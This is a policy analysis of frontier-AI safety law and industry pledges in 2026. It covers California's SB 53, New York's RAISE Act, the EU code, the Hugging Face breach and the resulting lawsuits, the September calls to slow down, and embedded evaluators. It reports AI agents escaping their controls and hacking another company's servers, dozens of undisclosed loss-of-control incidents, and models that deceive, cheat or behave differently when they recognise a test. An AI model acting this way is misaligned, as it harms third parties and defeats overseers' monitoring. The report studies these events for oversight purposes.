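The code's safety chapter gives companies less freedom than the American laws do. Signatories must consider four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. They must send the full framework to the Commission's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks. The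 regulator therefore learns more about a framework in Europe than in California, though the public may learn less.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the code, especially its copyright rules, as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. A company can fairly object if a voluntary code adds duties that legislators never voted for. But Meta must still comply with the Act, and has to persuade the Commission that it does so without relying on the code.

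| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
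| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives New York's penalties, and Davis Polk describes the attorney general's role in enforcing the Act. The maximum American penalties are tiny for the companies concerned. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in revenue in early 2026, according to Gallagher. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum EU penalty would be about $600 million.

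### Can a company lower its own duty?

California's law lets a large developer change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require it to get approval or wait before acting on the change. Suppose a model fails one of the company's own release conditions on 1 March. As the law is worded, the company could drop the condition on 2 March, release the model on 3 March and publish the new framework and its justification on 1 April.

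New York's amended law follows California's approach, though the Department of Financial Services might use its rule-making power to add conditions. In Europe, a signatory must send a revised framework to the AI Office within days and record what it changed and why. Revising the framework doesn't change the company's duty under the Act to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission could still object that the new version is too weak.

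Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, kept its legal duty under the law small without weakening any existing commitment. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, it was therefore changing a voluntary policy. The legal duty to justify a change within 30 days probably did not apply, but Anthropic published a long explanation.

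A lawyer advising any company would probably recommend the same split, since a more detailed legal framework creates more ways to break the law. California's ban on false statements limits the harm from this split because it covers what a developer says about its "management of catastrophic risk" in any document. Anthropic can abandon its voluntary policy, but it would risk a penalty if it claimed to follow the policy while knowingly ignoring it. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

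Vague wording can also let companies avoid these duties. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it might not seem to have met that requirement, but said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general could take such a dispute to court, but no independent body can settle it before a model goes on sale.

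Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that the law's openness is a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards. He is probably right about the tests themselves, since Anthropic had to replace its own fixed tests within about a year. Gallagher answers that legislators can stop companies from writing their own standards without writing the standards themselves. American accounting rules, for example, come from an expert nonprofit that a federal regulator oversees. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods.

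Such bodies would take years to build. Legislators could fix part of the problem sooner by requiring companies to publish any weakening of their safety frameworks before it takes effect. This requirement would need no technical expertise, and it would stop a company from changing the rules for a model that had just failed them.

### Models below the computing threshold

Both American laws use computing power to identify dangerous models, but this measure is becoming less reliable because better methods now let companies build stronger models with less computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

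SB 53 almost certainly still applies to Anthropic as a company. A developer becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and nothing in the definition ends that status if its later models are smaller. Kaplan wrote "most", which suggests that at least one Claude model was above the threshold. Anthropic's revenue is also far more than $500 million.

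A developer's "frontier models" are subject to the law's main duties, which are to cover them in a framework, publish a report at release and disclose incidents. For a model below 10²⁶ operations, the law only encourages a company to report incidents. Anthropic could therefore be a large frontier developer whose best-known products mostly fall outside these duties. On that reading, it publishes safety documents for those products voluntarily.

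Part of the gap may close under the law's counting method, which adds up the original training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training run and another 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law would apply. The text does not mention the computing power a company uses on one model to produce training material for another. Kaplan may also have counted differently than a court would.

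The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European law but not the American ones. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. That power is a better long-term answer than a lower threshold, which better training methods would eventually make obsolete too. But it gives officials more discretion, and a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, whereas a fixed threshold lets the developer work that out before spending the money.

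### Why OpenAI did not have to report the breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting rule, but the rule did not apply. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell below the law's threshold. Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted his original bill.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains the result. Three of its four branches require death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale the law defines, and the break-in by hundreds of agents to another company's servers fell far short of that threshold. The fourth branch requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.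 Someone could argue that OpenAI's agents met that description because they escaped their controls, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, though no law required it to. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to protect their systems throughout a model's development and to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning those that could bypass "a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

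That wording fits the Hugging Face attack well. It would leave out agents that took over only OpenAI's own systems, as some did in early July, although an earlier report of that episode might have let outsiders ask questions before the attack. But the proposal would also bind OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, so the amendment would help the public learn about such incidents even if the developers preferred not to disclose them.

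Europe's rules have a similar gap. OpenAI's unreleased research prototype did most of the hacking, and Constantin noted that the EU's reporting rules may not cover it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so the EU has a stronger claim to a report about its part in the attack, though this distinction makes little sense to the owner of a hacked server.

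### The lawsuits over the breach

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit on 29 September 2026. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

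LASST relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST may still lose, because the computer crime law requires OpenAI to have acted knowingly. LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief officials and the public, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. Hugging Face would be the more natural plaintiff, and LASST's founder said he acted because Hugging Face had not. The suit seeks court orders rather than damages, and OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

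California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, rather than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

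The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but confirming that would require the missing details.

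OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The breakouts at Anthropic and Meta support the first point but do not address the allegation about warnings, which concerns what OpenAI's own staff knew in May and June.

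The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it names. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. Either way, OpenAI has more to fear from the other remedies, which include orders to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

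Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the breach. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company hid ChatGPT's risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. In September the state asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, a much stronger measure than anything in SB 53.

These cases show that general consumer law can turn a voluntary promise into a legal risk. If a company tells customers that it monitors its tests but does not, a state can sue it for deception even without an AI law. However, a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception. LASST also took much of its account from reports that OpenAI had chosen to publish or commission, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. This is a good reason to make incident reports compulsory.

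### The federal government

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI before Congress has agreed on a replacement. The president signed an executive order targeting state AI laws days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. In November 2025, 36 state and territorial attorneys general, including those of Republican states such as Utah and Tennessee, signed a letter opposing a federal ban on state AI rules, according to the California Attorney General's office. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, Gallagher reports.

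The administration has relied on an executive order that leaves testing before release voluntary. Companies helped edit the testing framework, which the government has not published, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding it is. The government has also used export controls to suspend an Anthropic model that was already on the market. California's SB 53 provides for fines but gives no official the power to withdraw a model. Developers can prepare for a published rule, even a strict one, much more easily than for an order directed at one product.

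According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals were before Congress on 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
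- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties.

All three would allow someone outside the company to decide that its safeguards were not good enough, which goes beyond the design that California, New York and the EU share. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would also make it easier for a victim such as Hugging Face to recover its losses. But most of that draft's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, and by then the leading developers will probably have released several more generations of models.

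### Do the rules protect careful firms or large ones?

Companies have lobbied for and against these laws, and sometimes the same company has done both. Pho reports that eight of California's members of Congress intervened over SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Andreessen Horowitz targeted the same bill with a website about China. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then wrote the thinnest framework it could defend. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked for a tougher law after its own accident. It may have done so to look responsible, and the timing fits that motive, but a company that expects closer scrutiny anyway also has an honest interest in seeing its rivals face the same rules.

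Supporters of regulation argue that it protects careful companies, because a rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Companies also take less legal risk by obeying a statute than by coordinating among themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that four subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a proposed class action, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models.

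SB 53 does little to protect careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. It requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, which helps outsiders compare companies, but a careless company can comply by promising very little. A rival that spends months on testing still bears the full competitive disadvantage of the delay.

Opponents answer that regulation entrenches large companies, which can afford the lawyers and already have the paperwork. The California Legislature noted that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law cost them least. The statement against Anthropic made a related charge about the company's lobbying.

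The charge has little force against the American state laws as they stand. Under SB 53, a company with $400 million in revenue needs no framework, and one that builds a product on somebody else's model normally has no duties. A company just above the $500 million line can afford to write a framework. The exemption creates the opposite problem, because a start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a very powerful model without having to write one. California's legislators foresaw this and wrote that smaller companies might need further legislation.

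The worry about entrenchment is more serious for a system of approvals like Senator Schiff's. A delay of several months could ruin a small developer, while Google could wait. Such a system would also do far more to protect a careful company from a reckless one. Legislators could reduce the burden on small developers by requiring approval only for models that tests show to have dangerous abilities, regardless of the developer's size, and by having the government pay for the evaluation. A small company would then face a long review only if its model could do as much damage as a large company's.

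## The 2026 calls to slow down and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, within nine hours of one another, the heads of four leading AI developers publicly endorsed a slower pace of development. On 29 September their companies, together with Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House that does not oblige any of them to slow down. By December Congress had passed no law to slow AI development.

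### One Saturday in September

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief notes that critics called their statement naive about China and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a dire warning about AI's threat to humanity.

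In the essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because companies now use it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

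He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study and correct those faults.

Berkowitz (2026) gives the order of events in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, xAI's Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

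These statements required no sacrifice from those who made them. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

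A slowdown that binds everyone suits the leader because it preserves its lead. It can also suit a company that is behind, as xAI was, if the companies ahead have to slow down more. Self-interest or sincere alarm could therefore explain all four endorsements, so the companies' later actions are better evidence of their motives.

### Who would slow down, and when

Amodei proposes that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. This would not stop AI training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

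Under the first step, every frontier developer would admit "embedded evaluators", outside assessors with roughly the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

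In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The third would bring in authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Amodei thinks they could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. But satellites could help count missile silos, and no comparable tool shows how fast a company's AI is improving itself.

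Hassabis had proposed a different approach in July, an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under a federal regulator's supervision. Citing a CNN report, Rubio-Licht (2026) writes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing such a body to test advanced models before release when the September statements appeared. FINRA can fine or expel firms. Without similar powers, an AI body might find a dangerous flaw in a model and be unable to stop the developer from releasing it.

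Musk suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals test their models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but they have a reason to exaggerate them too. Developers would also have to show unreleased products to their competitors.

Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The September statements did not meet that standard, since the four men had not agreed on what "slow" meant.

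On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would be compulsory. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

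| Proposal | Who takes part | How others could check | When a company would have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Every frontier developer, starting with Anthropic | Evaluators work inside the company | No fixed delay |
| Democratic coordination (Amodei) | Developers in democracies, with government support | Embedded evaluators | Under limits they have yet to negotiate |
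| Global coordination (Amodei) | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Unsolved | Depends on the agreement |
| Standards body (Hassabis) | Leading developers, under American leadership | The body tests their models | Before release |
| Mutual testing (Musk) | Four American companies and three or four Chinese ones | Rivals test one another's models | Before release |
| Waiting period (Amodei, November) | All frontier developers in the US, by law | Embedded evaluators and an agency | 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research |

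Only the waiting period has a fixed length, though somebody would still have to decide when a model was "significantly" more capable.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, according to passages quoted with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both positions count against Sacks's suspicion, because a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one lenient federal rule and protection from lawsuits.

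### The four layers of the accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, alongside Amodei and Musk. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should establish:

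1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also prevent the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
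4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The design fits the failures at OpenAI fairly well. A checking team or an auditor might have found the gaps in the company's monitoring, and a board committee in direct contact with the auditors would have been more likely to hear about the agents' message board. But no layer includes a report to the public, so outsiders may never learn what an auditor found.

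The 2023 commitments listed actions for companies to take, such as marking AI-generated pictures and reporting on each major model, while the accord mostly covers who should check a company's work. The accord goes further in that respect, because the earlier text did not require an independent auditor or a board committee.

The accord has no deadlines or penalties, and nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described it as a start, while Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026,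 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Signing could still have legal consequences, since a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face a state lawsuit like California's against OpenAI.

### What had changed by December

Anthropic is the only signatory with a public record of carrying out the third layer. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

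OpenAI had let METR investigators into its offices for six days in August, before the accord, but there is no public evidence that it has since given evaluators permanent access. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have not announced auditors under the accord either, though they may have made private arrangements, since nothing obliges them to report. Some of the accord's other layers describe bodies that companies already had. OpenAI, for example, could cite its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees it.

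Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access during development matters. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release, and those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. A model may do harm inside the company months earlier, and much of the risk depends on how staff monitor it and respond to warnings. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument, because an unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack.

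Evaluators who are given access cannot always share what they learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

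Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could accelerate the race. But readers must trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Relying on METR is still better than trusting Anthropic alone. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence would make the conclusions more convincing.

The evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admits in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it less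 reason than a nonprofit to recommend holding a model back.

Even a fully independent evaluator can only advise unless someone is required to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty to fix deficiencies. Otherwise, she warned, an evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

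### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic took three further steps on its own on 30 November. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a vast amount of data. Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. And it paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

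According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and stronger security for the next generation than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred caused the delay. If so, Anthropic acted before an accident forced it to, whereas OpenAI paused in August after its agents had attacked another company.

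The day after the announcement, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI progress to estimate how far these steps would push back particular milestones (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Its median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the actual effect would be slightly larger.

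The figure is probably so small because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its other research. Researchers can keep improving their methods during those six weeks and use the improvements when the run begins. On these numbers, every two or three weeks of pretraining delay postpones the danger by about a day.

The 14-day wait might do more, because it would slow the process by which each model helps build the next. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group's model predicts that full automation of that research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would be delayed by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. Lifland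 calls both estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

No public reply from Anthropic to the estimate is known. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, said the company is also making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the training delay, not any effect of that move. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect the next model better and align it more reliably, which the estimate does not measure. The delay could make that model harder to steal even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

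Lifland has a larger disagreement with Amodei, who considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

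Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind Anthropic's steps. Amodei describes his "race to the top" as persuasion by example. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that leading the field also speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up AI. Evidence that the method works comes mainly from Amodei's own account of recruiting.

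### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together risk violating American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds outright, which can include agreements among competitors to limit output. Lawfare warns that a joint pause could look like a detailed agreement about when rivals will bring products to market. Clear triggers and end dates make a pause credible, but they also make it look more like an illegal agreement.

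*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argues that companies can structure safety talks without one. Altman also said OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Amodei makes the narrower claim that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

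They could all be right, because companies can share testing methods without agreeing on release dates. The subscribers' proposed class action over an alleged slowdown shows the legal risk is real, even if the claim fails. But competition law does not prevent a company from delaying its own model, as Anthropic did.

### China and the White House

China limits how much time a purely American slowdown could gain. Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He had hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment, which is more than that lead allows, so the United States would need either an agreement with China or a longer lead to gain that much time.

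Amodei supports bills to tighten controls on exports of advanced chips, and he welcomed an incident hotline that the White House has established with China. The hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't commit either to a slower pace. Export controls might make China less willing to agree to a slowdown, particularly if it saw the agreement as a way to keep it behind.

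The Trump administration could remove much of the legal doubt by backing a common rule, but it prefers self-regulation. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. This argument is at odds with the accord he hosted, whose third layer relies on outsiders doing that.

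### What growth pays for

The share offerings gave companies a reason to promise growth while warning about its dangers. Basu reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Prospectuses normally include such warnings to protect a company from later claims that it hid a risk, but the valuation depends on selling ever more capable models.

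Altman said OpenAI would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", and that a private company could do its safety work more easily. Staying private may well remove some pressure from quarterly results. But private investors also expect a return, and at the end of September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

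Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading. The money it had raised made a delay easier to afford, but the company also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the $17 billion Anthropic reported for the third quarter. A company with such obligations can postpone a training run for six weeks while it sells its existing models. Holding back new models for long would be harder, because customers could move to a competitor while the company still had to pay for computing power.
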